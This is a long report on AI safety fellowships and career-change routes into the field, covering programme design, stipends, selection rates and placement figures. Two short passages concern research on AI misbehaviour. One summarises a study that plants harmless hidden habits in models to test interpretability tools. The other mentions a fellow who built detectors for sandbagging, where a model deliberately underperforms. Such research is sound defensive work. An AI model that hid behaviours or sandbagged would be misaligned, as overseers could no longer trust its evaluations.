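# Fellowships for mid-career professionals switching into AI safety research

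## Which programmes take career changers, and who takes part

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Policy work, a separate profession, has the same goal but pursues it through laws and institutions. People come to technical safety from software engineering, physics, mathematics and many other fields. Aspiring researchers usually enter through a fellowship, a paid programme of fixed length, typically a few months. Fellows do research under an experienced researcher, called a mentor or supervisor, usually without becoming employees of the host. The aim is for each fellow to leave with a paper, dataset or other finished work to show employers.

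Some fellows are mid-career professionals, meaning people with several years of paid work in another field. It is hard to find out how many, because few programmes admit them separately and organisers use "mid-career" loosely enough that it can cover a 26-year-old engineer.

### Three routes into the field

The student route starts at university, with an AI safety group, an introductory course and perhaps a small research project. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, runs a programme of such projects called Impact Research Groups. Its co-director, Joe Hardie, said in an interview with Gergő Gaspar that about 40 students, most of them undergraduates, spend a few hours a week for eight weeks on a question pitched by a mentor. The subjects include technical AI safety, animal welfare and biosecurity.

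People on the PhD route enter AI safety research through a doctorate in the field or in a related subject such as machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data. Career changers enter from a job, though some earned a doctorate years ago in another subject, such as chemistry.

Some people take more than one route. MATS, one of the largest fellowship programmes, suggests a master's or PhD in AI safety as one way to prepare for its fellowship, and some people go from a fellowship into a doctorate. An undergraduate, a doctoral student and a former Google engineer can end up in the same cohort, which is a large part of why it is difficult to tell afterwards what effect each route had.

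Students get more help before they apply than professionals do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, credits university groups with reaching huge numbers of promising young people at very low cost. Kairos, the organisation that supports these groups, had three employees until shortly before the review appeared. Advisory organisations such as Successif and High Impact Professionals offer experienced people career advice and events, but the review finds nothing for professionals that works at a comparable scale, and its author doubts that the university-group format would work for them. So professionals who want to switch mostly apply to the same fellowships as everyone else.

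### The main programmes

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is Arcadia Impact's research programme. It is unrelated to the UK government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which has the same acronym. Participants work in London for 13 weeks in teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper. LASR Labs pays each participant £15,000 towards living costs. Arcadia aims the programme at people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year.

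MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a nonprofit that matches fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups, mainly in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 fellowship lasted 12 weeks, and its autumn one lasted 10. MATS added the autumn fellowship as part of a move to three cohorts a year. About three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to MATS (2026).

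ARENA is a five-week course in London rather than a fellowship. It teaches the engineering that safety research needs, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do). Participants get only the last week for a project of their own. It is included here because people use it as a step towards the fellowships and its organisers publish unusually detailed figures on who attends.

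Two AI companies run their own fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives outside engineers and researchers four months of funding and an Anthropic mentor, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for "external researchers, engineers, and practitioners". It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing resources and mentors, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

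### "Mid-career" as a description of the intake

None of these five programmes requires a career in another field. LASR Labs says it has no specific experience requirements and that its past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. Hardie told Gaspar that most participants "tend to be somewhat more experienced", without giving numbers. He added that most already understand AI safety and are motivated by it when they arrive, and suspected that this reflects where Arcadia advertises. Mid-career professionals with no contact with the field may be welcome to apply but never see the adverts.

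Anthropic came closest to naming career changers as its audience. When it announced its programme in 2024, as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, it described the focus as "helping mid-career technical professionals transition into the AI safety research space", though the same sentence said the programme was open to people of any background or career stage. Anthropic has dropped the quoted phrase from its current call. It now tells applicants that they need no PhD, prior machine-learning experience or published papers, and mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

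The new wording removes credentials that a physicist or a security engineer is likely to lack, which should help career changers. It also helps a gifted 21-year-old who lacks the same credentials. Anthropic doesn't break down its roughly 200 fellows by age or experience, so although the wording shows whom the company now addresses, it isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic is admitting fewer career changers.

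Other programmes advertise in much the same way. OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgement and execution ahead of credentials. MATS lists undergraduates, PhD students, early-career engineers and senior technical leads among the people it takes. MATS reports that 48% of its participants in the winter of 2023–24 were studying for a degree. When asked what they might otherwise have done that winter, 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment (the part of safety work concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). This is a loose proxy for the share of career changers, because participants could give several answers and new graduates could also have named such a job. The figures are also almost three years old, and MATS has grown a great deal since.

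ERA, another fellowship programme, publishes biographies of its fellows. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a former Google software engineer and a man who trained in theoretical physics and then spent a decade as an investigative journalist. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an Oxford mathematics undergraduate and a former machine-learning engineer. The undergraduate had already done safety research with another organisation, and so may well have been the more experienced of the two in this field.

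ARENA is where actual counts exist. Its reports on three cohorts give these figures:

| Cohort | Participants | Software engineers | Holding or pursuing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, September–October 2024 | 33 | 10 with more than four years' experience | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 5 with more than one year | 11 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 7 with more than one year | 7 |

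The shares of engineers in the three cohorts, 30%, 18% and 24%, aren't directly comparable because the definition changed. The 2024 figure counts people with more than four years in the job, while the later two count anyone with more than one. Some of the seven engineers in the 2026 cohort may have had ten years' experience, or all of them may have had only two. Still, 4.0 had more engineers with over four years' experience than 5.0, where only five people met even the looser definition.

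ARENA's organisers wrote that the shift away from engineers in 5.0 was "not a deliberate choice". Their best guess is that selection favoured people who could show substantial engagement with AI safety. That seems plausible, and such a preference would disadvantage career changers in general, since someone who has spent eight years working on payment systems has had less time to build a record in AI safety than a doctoral student based near a safety group. Eight of the 28 people in the 5.0 cohort were already alignment researchers.

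In its report on 7.0, ARENA wrote that "a large proportion" of the cohort were mid-career software engineers hoping to leave ordinary software work for AI safety. According to the same report, seven of the 29 participants were software engineers, and the vast majority of the cohort were between their mid-twenties and early thirties. "Mid-career" here may therefore mean only a few years into a first career.

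Practical matters probably also keep some older applicants away. Several ARENA 4.0 participants said it was hard to take five weeks off work with about a month's notice between selection and the start, and the organisers concluded that they had likely lost good people as a result. They have since extended the notice to about six weeks, but nine of the 34 people first selected for ARENA 7.0 could not attend, for various personal reasons.

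### Programmes built for experienced people

Some small programmes are exceptions to the open-door rule. Arcadia Impact runs the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, a mostly remote programme in which experienced engineers work on practical projects, mainly evaluations. Its first project contributed to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing AI models. Hardie called the programme entry-level only in the sense of entering AI safety, since many participants were senior engineers. Most people in the first round already knew the organisers and had been invited to apply.

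The other exception is the MATS Residency, launched in August 2026, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for experienced academics, researchers and industry professionals from adjacent fields. Applicants must have research experience, as MATS says the track is not for people who are new to research. A machine-learning professor would fit, but a software engineer who has spent 15 years shipping products would probably have to apply for an ordinary fellowship instead.

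Arcadia's founders came out of university groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they initially set out to serve students in London. Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia had since become more focused on professionals because of demand. A few years earlier, AI safety had been a niche subject with little press. Then ChatGPT and its successors made AI visible and showed that it was capable, and more experienced people wanted to contribute. Arcadia added programmes for them and kept the student ones. Hardie did not claim that professionals become better researchers, and a shift driven by demand should not count as evidence that they do.

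### How many places, and how hard to get

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Both figures deserve some caution. The author attributed the acceptance rates to their own "not-yet-published" research, which was "coming soon". As of early December 2026, the data do not appear to have been published, so outsiders cannot check which programmes were counted.

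A total of 2,000 is possible, but the best-known programmes together fall well short of it. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, so three cohorts make roughly 360 a year. Anthropic's 200 or so fellows are spread over nearly two years, and ARENA's cohorts have around 30 people each. Most of the 2,000 would have to come from many other programmes, and the figure must depend heavily on whether part-time and remote programmes count as fellowships.

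The 3% figure is also lower than the rates at MATS and ARENA. MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. Its unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. ARENA 7.0 selected 34 people from about 370 new applications, roughly 9%. These are still long odds for somebody thinking of leaving a good job, but they overstate how hard it is to get in somewhere. People can apply to several programmes, and a form that takes an hour or two, as MATS said its summer 2026 form did, attracts applicants who have little chance.

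The MATS analysis also describes how the organisers scored applicants for empirical research, the largest track. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%, so software engineering was worth at most 10.5 of the 100 total points. The organisers then multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects on offer, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. A physicist whose work they judged distant could therefore get at most 30 of the 50 research points.

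## How the programmes turn professionals into researchers

### A LASR Labs round, from application to paper

The next LASR Labs round runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, and applications closed on 20 September 2026. LASR Labs planned to send offers in November, after a skills assessment and an interview. Its call for applications doesn't describe the assessment. Joe Hardie told Gaspar that applicants in an earlier round sent a CV and a few written answers, took a compulsory coding test and then had an interview. About 500 people applied to that round, and Arcadia brought in contractors to help read the applications.

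The coding test is probably the easiest part for a working engineer, because it is similar to their day job. The written application may be harder. LASR Labs looks for machine-learning engineering experience and expects successful applicants to have done things like research in a relevant field, machine learning in industry or a PhD. A back-end developer who has never trained a model would probably need to spend some evenings training one before applying.

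The timing is awkward too. An offer in November leaves six to ten weeks before the start, but senior staff in Britain must often give three months' notice. They would have to negotiate an early release or resign before knowing whether they had a place.

Participants spend the first week, which LASR Labs calls week 0, deciding what to work on. They study a handful of possible projects, criticise them and consider how each might reduce the risk from advanced AI. At the end they state their preferences, and LASR Labs sorts them into teams. Many engineers are used to solving problems that someone else has judged worth solving. Week 0 gives them some practice in judging which questions are worth pursuing and which experiments will answer them, a skill known as research taste. LASR Labs says that learning to recognise promising projects "often takes many years".

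Each team then has twelve weeks to write a paper and either submit it to a conference or workshop or post it as a preprint. The supervisor usually comes from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research or a university. LASR Labs staff manage the projects and run workshops on writing, engineering and research. A supervisor can warn people who have never written a paper early on that an experiment won't answer their question, and staff can press them to finish the draft. Teams have done well by academic standards, with three papers at the main NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. However, a future employer can't easily tell from a team paper who did what.

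### What one team produced

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports work by a four-person team from the winter 2026 round on how researchers test interpretability tools. To test a tool, researchers train a model to have an odd habit and then check whether the tool can discover it from the model's internals. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. Existing tools often do well on these tests, and the team wanted to know whether that was because the tools are good or because the usual training makes the habit unrealistically easy to find.

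They chose three harmless habits: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained each habit into models using seven methods. Six train a finished model further, for instance on sample conversations or invented news articles. The seventh builds the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The team trained 61 models this way, all built on two small base models of about a billion parameters, and made another 96 by distillation, in which one model picks up a habit by training on another's outputs.

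A model that shows its habit more often is easier to detect, however it acquired the habit. The team could therefore have mistaken a difference in how often the models showed a habit for a difference between training methods. To prevent this, they adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it at about the same rate, in nearly all cases within six percentage points of a reference version.

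Large differences remained. One of the four tools the team tested was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal state. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in the distilled ones. With this tool and one other, the more realistic seventh method gave the lowest or nearly the lowest score for every habit. The other methods had no consistent order. A tool's success on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a flaw nobody had planted. The team acknowledge that the models were small and the habits benign, so the result needs repeating on larger models with dangerous behaviours.

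A good software engineer could do much of this work on arrival, including training 157 models, keeping track of them and running the same tests on each. A software job is less likely to teach people what to hold constant in an experiment, or to make them publish their own mistakes. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, disclose that one of their datasets turned out after the experiments to contain many duplicates.

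The paper is limited evidence about career changers for two reasons. First, it appeared in July 2026, about three months after a 13-week round starting in January would have ended, and the team had a further grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Twelve weeks may be enough for a submission, but this project needed more. Second, the first author, Szablewski, was a recent computer science graduate from Cambridge, so we can't tell from the paper what a team of former engineers would have managed.

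### A mentor and a compute budget

At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for compute, the processing time that experiments use. Few people could spend the four-month total of about $60,000 on a side project. Fellows mostly work with openly available models and public interfaces, so they learn methods they can keep using elsewhere.

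Anthropic's advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A version of the terms on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page gives the 80% figure for "one of our earlier cohorts", and Anthropic's current call says over 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. Both figures could be right, since fellows may have written papers they haven't published, and recent fellows have had less time. The 65% figure is the better guide for an applicant.

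The design suits people who can already run a technical project. Jason Koeller, for example, had worked in research and machine learning for years before he moved into AI safety. According to his profile at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, he has a doctorate in theoretical physics and co-founded a battery start-up, where he led software and machine learning. As an Anthropic Fellow, he built detectors for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms.

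### Engineering without a paper

The AI Safety Engineering Taskforce asks experienced engineers to do something closer to their existing work. Its main product is Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes it as the result of several months' work by the UK's AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Researchers often publish tests with code that worked well enough for one paper but breaks on other people's computers. Taskforce engineers rewrite this code, check it and fix it when other software changes. The collection had more than 90 tests in September 2025, and the AI Security Institute put it at over 200 in 2026.

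Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from autumn 2025, lists the project's contributors. Matt Fisher, an engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, began as a volunteer in July 2024 and became a paid contractor in January 2025, working 20 to 30 hours a week. Another contributor worked 15 to 20 hours a week while employed as a senior engineer at an Australian bank. People with this much experience can be useful within weeks, and some can start without leaving their jobs.

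They learn less about choosing research questions, and the income is insecure. Arcadia Impact had asked the UK institute to fund the equivalent of 3 full-time staff on the project, up from 1.5, but the institute's next contract paid for 1.2. Arcadia then asked for $50,000 to cover the gap, and individual grantmakers supplied it. More recently, Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, wrote that a restructuring was under way and future hiring was uncertain.

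### Fourteen Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time course for people who can't leave their work, studies or families for months. The first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00, worked through ARENA's materials in pairs with a remote teaching assistant, and spent the last three weeks on a project. They also studied alone for nearly three and a half hours a week. That adds up to roughly 140 hours, compared with about 500 for 13 full-time weeks at LASR Labs. TARA had to leave out reinforcement learning to fit the time available.

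TARA selected 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars, and those who finished got 165 back. On average, they estimated that they had a 41.8% chance of completing the ARENA material on their own. People are not very good at estimating their own chances, but the fixed Saturday sessions probably helped.

The round cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 899 per participant. Free venues and volunteer organisers kept this well below the true cost. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, an organiser estimates that the format is still 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship. But the estimate compares a course with a research programme, and a TARA graduate may need the fellowship as well.

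When the organisers wrote their report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects. Broeren later reported that 9 of 15 tracked 2025 graduates, or 60%, had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If those 15 came from the 19 finishers and the other four found nothing, the share would be 47%. Even that would be a good result for fourteen Saturdays if the course caused it, but some of these people might have found positions anyway, and TARA doesn't separate students from professionals. The course has since grown, and Kyriacos (2026) reported about 75 accepted participants across six cities early in the year.

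### What the switch costs

LASR Labs pays participants £15,000 for 13 weeks, equivalent to £60,000 a year. An earlier round, with a March 2026 deadline, paid £11,000. Participants also get food, office space and flights.

For comparison, the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed in February 2025) advertised a temporary London post at £85,000 to £135,000. This pay band comes from one government employer and is at least a year and a half old, so it only roughly indicates what a senior engineer earns. However, the post is close to the kind of job a career changer might want. The table shows how much gross pay someone would lose by leaving a job at either end of the band, joining LASR Labs and then searching for work without income. The search times are assumptions, because LASR Labs reports that most alumni find work in the field but not how long it takes.

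| Previous salary | Job ready at the end | Three months' search | Six months' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| £85,000 | £6,250 | £27,500 | £48,750 |
| £135,000 | £18,750 | £52,500 | £86,250 |

The job search after the programme matters more financially than the size of the stipend. Someone who earned £85,000 loses £6,250 over the whole programme, then about £7,100 for every month without work. A job offer before April, or a few months of funding afterwards, would help more than a bigger stipend. Missed pension contributions add to the loss. In *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, a newer advert, the institute promises to contribute 28.97% of base salary to a pension.

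Anthropic's advertised London stipend was £2,310 a week, equivalent to about £120,000 a year. An engineer earning £85,000 a year would get a raise, but only for four months.

LASR Labs requires full-time attendance in London, and the support it lists doesn't include childcare or the cost of moving a family. A parent in Manchester would have to either pay for a second home or see their children only at weekends. LASR Labs helps foreign participants apply for a visa under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, but that visa is temporary, so those who then find a permanent job in London will need a different visa.

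### Experienced people in the job market

Interviews published in 2026 suggest that six months of searching is a plausible assumption. The interviews covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who hire or match candidates. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in fields including technology, law, government and healthcare. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests, several interviews and a trial. Seven of the professionals said they had reached a point where carrying on no longer seemed sustainable.

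Employers often couldn't tell how useful candidates' previous experience was. Three organisations admitted having difficulty with credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions on topics such as attendance at events and familiarity with the field's vocabulary. Someone who has spent 15 years in a hospital or a ministry will tend to do badly on these questions, even if they might do the job well.

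The employers had reasons to be careful. One had received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well.

These interviews are a poor guide to how often people fail. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, which probably attracted people who were struggling, and the interviewers didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Many also wanted jobs in operations, communications, policy or product management. The strongest practical argument for a fellowship is that an engineer who wants to do research can finish with code or a paper to show an employer, but a policy official has no obvious equivalent.

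### Whether fellowships are the wrong entrance

An essay from 2026 argues that fellowships fail mid-career people because they were designed for beginners, and that it is unreasonable to ask someone established to give up a job and most of their pay for three months with no promise of work at the end. It suggests that AI safety organisations instead seek out and invite people with strong records. The proposal is modelled on Praxis, an event whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results, gave them some reading and two days of talks, and then helped those who were interested with applications. Professionals who decided to switch would get a career transition grant, such as the ones offered by the training organisation BlueDot, and an introduction to possible co-founders or advisers.

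The grant is the best part of the plan because it could pay for the months of searching, which account for most of the loss in the table.

The author is less convincing on training, and suggests that about a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach a professional enough about AI safety. That may be enough for a communications director, but it can't be for most people who want to do technical research, since ARENA takes five full-time weeks just to teach the tools.

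One reader replied that requiring people to give something up for a fellowship might be useful, because those who accept are likely to be committed. The reader conceded that family obligations stop even some very committed people, but still thought such filters underrated. Organisations do need to know who will stay when the work gets dull, and they can't learn that from a free weekend with interesting speakers. But giving up a salary also selects for savings, a well-paid partner and no children, none of which makes anyone a better researcher. TARA's fourteen Saturdays and refundable bond also test commitment, and participants can keep their jobs while they find out whether they like the work.

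## What happened to participants afterwards

The usual measure of a programme's success is its placement rate, the share of former participants who work in AI safety at a stated later date. Programmes calculate it in different ways, and several do not report the date or the number of people. Each organisation in the table counted its own participants.

| Programme | Date of figure | People | Definition of success | Result |
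|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 2026 | Not published | "Gone on to work in AI safety/security" | 90% |
| MATS | Early to mid 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Doing alignment work, including independently | 78% |
| MATS | By January 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working in AI safety or security | About 80% |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | First cohort, planned size 10 to 15 | Joined Anthropic full-time | 40% |
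| Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | Past cohorts, from over 200 fellows in all | Joined Anthropic full-time | Over 35% |
| ARENA 6.0 | October 2025 | 27 | Confirmed offer of full-time safety work | 4 people |
| ARENA 7.0 | February 2026 | 29 | In a recruitment process for a safety job | 4 people |

### LASR Labs and its 90%

LASR Labs has the highest figure, 90%, and explains it least. Its advert for the summer 2025 round listed some of its alumni's employers but gave no percentage. The 90% appears in the advert for summer 2026 and, unchanged, in the one for January 2027. Neither gives a denominator, a date or a definition. Judging by team sizes, about 40 people took part in 2023 and 2024, so there must be many more alumni by now. The 90% could cover all of them or only a small group, such as 20 people who answered an email.

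The phrase "gone on to work" in the field is also loose, because it covers someone who did a six-month contract at a safety organisation and then went back to a bank. LASR Labs adds that many alumni have continued with their supervisors or are doing safety research in PhD programmes, but it's unclear whether the 90% includes them. An engineer who gave up a salary probably wants to know how many people found paid jobs, which the 90% figure doesn't show.

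Alumni of LASR Labs have joined the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI, among others. Felix Hofstätter took part in 2023, when the programme was called AI Safety Hub Labs, and later supervised a LASR team while at Apollo.

The publication record is easier to check, because conferences list the papers they accept. AI Safety Hub (2023) reported five papers by 22 participants, three of which workshops had accepted by then. In the end, four of the five 2023 teams had papers accepted at workshops or at the ICLR conference. In 2024, NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers. NeurIPS accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers, one of them as an oral presentation. LASR Labs reports three main-conference papers for 2025. If these are the same papers, half is a better result than five out of five the year before, because workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference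 and accept unfinished work more readily.

### Anthropic's hiring rate

According to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship*, Anthropic announced its first results on 11 December 2025, reporting that 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full-time and 80% had published their work as papers. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, 40% was four to six people, and one more hire would have raised the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

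The current hiring rate of over 35% is therefore only a small fall, and it is more impressive now that the programme is far larger. If nearly all of the 200 or so fellows belong to "past cohorts", Anthropic has hired about 70 of them. The publication rate has fallen more, to over 65%. When it announced the programme, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

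The 35% counts only fellows hired by Anthropic, so the share who moved into safety work anywhere must be higher. Anthropic says it has supported "many more fellows" into full-time safety work at other organisations, but it doesn't say how many. Its researchers spend four months working with each fellow before the company decides whom to hire, which makes the fellowship partly a long job interview. That suits an engineer who wants to work at Anthropic, but the 35% is of little use to someone who would rather work elsewhere.

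OpenAI's first fellows don't finish until February 2027, so there are no results for them yet.

### ARENA's last-day surveys

On the last day of the course, ARENA asks participants about jobs. At the end of 6.0, four of the 27 had confirmed offers of full-time safety work starting within four months. ARENA describes these as offers to pursue "or to continue pursuing" such work, so some of the four may have been in the field already. At least two others were in recruitment processes. At the end of 7.0, four of the 29 were in recruitment processes, one of them as a direct result of the course, and ARENA mentioned no confirmed offers.

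These lower numbers can't fairly be compared with 80% or 90%, because almost everyone else in both cohorts was applying for safety jobs or planning to, and hiring can take months. The surveys come too early to measure placement. Applicants would learn much more from a short follow-up after a year, and ARENA already has everybody's contact details.

### The people who didn't answer

In its first large follow-up survey, in early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, but they made up only 46% of the alumni, so the figure may not hold for the whole group.

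There must have been about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't answer the survey. The 78% of respondents doing alignment work comes to 56 people. If none of the 85 were doing alignment work, the true share was 36% (56 of 157). If all of them were, it was 90% (141 of 157). Neither extreme is likely. Alumni working in the field were probably more likely to answer, and if the 85 were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the share was about 57%. We can't determine the true share from the survey.

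The range also depends on whether independent research counts. Only 49% of respondents were working or interning at an organisation, while the other 29% were doing research independently. If we count only the first group, the range becomes 22% to 76%. Independent research can be a good start, but the income is insecure. One respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful.

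MATS also reported that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as posts on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can publish. Tracked papers are a better measure. According to the cohort totals in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) in cohorts 5.0 to 8.1 had at least one publication. In the next cohort, 9.0, only 12 of 87 did, mostly because they had had about six months to publish.

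### MATS's 80%, and an outside count

In its 2024 report, MATS said it was also researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this information was usually public. That would largely solve the problem of non-response. The newer 80% figure may come from this work, though MATS doesn't explain its method in the adverts that use it. In one advert, MATS applies the figure only to alumni who graduated before 2025. In a later one, it mentions 446 fellows and says that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security, without giving a cut-off. Leaving out people who have only just finished is reasonable, but readers of the later advert would not know that MATS might have done so.

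For 80% of the 157 alumni in the 2024 survey to be in the field, about 82% of those who didn't answer would have to be in it, a slightly higher share than among those who did. That could have happened, because the alumni have had longer to find jobs and "safety or security" is broader than alignment. MATS reported that mentors in winter 2023–24 were more cautious, and thought 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from a safety team within a year.

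Another MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, but its published results are inconsistent. In the table, between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, while the text below it gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. For one cohort, the table puts 94% at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if most people were counted in both categories. MATS (2026) warns that the survey attracts successful alumni and should be used only as an upper bound. When asked what had helped them, respondents most often cited increased skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

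The only count from outside the programmes is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. The estimate is rough, and Clay called it "directional". The dataset covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, including some who were still taking part, and about a third of the profiles come from policy or journalism fellowships. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit".

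Clay's count of repeat fellowships needed less judgement. After their fellowship, 11% of people did another one. The figure was 7% at MATS and 20% at ERA. One reader of the review saw nothing wrong with this, since some people need six months rather than three to change careers. For someone who has left a well-paid job, though, a second fellowship means several more months on a stipend.

### Who would have got there anyway

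To judge how much good a programme did, we need to know its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Even a perfect placement rate doesn't measure this.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, made up of readings and group discussions, took 342 people from 450 applications at a cost of £440 each. BlueDot later looked them up online, sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 (36%) were working more or less full-time on AI safety. Eighteen participants were already doing so when they joined, which leaves 105. Of those, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

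The course can be credited with 123, 105 or about 20 people, depending on who is counted. It cost roughly £150,000 in total, or £1,200 for each person working in the field and £7,500 for each person who would not otherwise have entered it.

The figure of 20 is BlueDot's own judgement and could be too high or too low. Some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot also thinks it helped the 85 find useful work sooner. If it saved each of them six months (an assumption, as BlueDot gives no average), that would add more than 40 years of work.

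This problem is worse for fellowships because they are much more selective. BlueDot accepted three quarters of its applicants, while MATS accepts fewer than one in ten. A fellowship that picks people with good research records and a strong interest in safety is picking people whom employers would want anyway. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows work in the field two years later. That 80% placement rate could mean the programme added 20 people, if 60 would have entered the field without it, or only five, if 75 would have.

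Participants' own estimates give a little evidence of the programmes' effects. ARENA 7.0's participants thought they would have needed about 9.4 weeks to learn alone what the course taught in four, so it may have saved them about five weeks. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and just 10% said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months.

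Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out would be much better. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list for summer 2026, and in a year or two it could check what they and the fellows are doing. The comparison would be imperfect, because the fellows ranked higher to begin with and some of the others will have gone to LASR Labs or elsewhere. But if 80% of fellows and 70% of the waiting list were working in AI safety, it would be hard to credit the programme with the whole 80%.

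### No separate results for career changers

LASR Labs, MATS, Anthropic and ARENA don't publish separate results for career changers. Four people were in recruitment processes at the end of ARENA 7.0, but ARENA didn't say whether any of them were software engineers. The oldest participant in ARENA 6.0, a 53-year-old with experience in software and consulting, was about as satisfied with their progress as the youngest, who was 18. This is encouraging, but it reflects only one person's opinion of the course.

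MATS could probably fill the gap most easily. It has already matched fellows' applications to their later publications and, in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, to their mentors' ratings. It tested factors like education and coding-test scores, but not years of work in another field. Most applicants will have put their work history on a CV, so adding it shouldn't take long.

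Without such a breakdown, readers can learn little about any one group from an overall rate. If a programme has 100 alumni, of whom 80 work in AI safety and 25 were career changers, the rate for career changers could be anywhere from 20% (if all 75 of the others work in the field) to 100%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but a mid-career applicant can't assume that their own chance is 80%.

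Getting a job in the field does not always mean the move was a good one. One MATS alumnus, a former machine-learning engineer, thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Before resigning, an applicant could reasonably ask a programme how many of its recent fellows came from full-time jobs outside AI safety, how many of those now have paid work in it, and how long they spent looking.

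## Whether career changers make more or better researchers

Recruiting career changers produces more researchers if it adds years of safety research that would not otherwise have happened, and better researchers if they do higher-quality work. A programme could easily do one without the other, for instance by bringing in a hundred competent engineers who all go on to do unremarkable research. Because the programmes don't publish separate results for career changers, the evidence on both questions is indirect.

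### What employers say they need

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in late 2025. They described a field with plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Guidance gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, so organisations without spare supervisors hire people who need little supervision.

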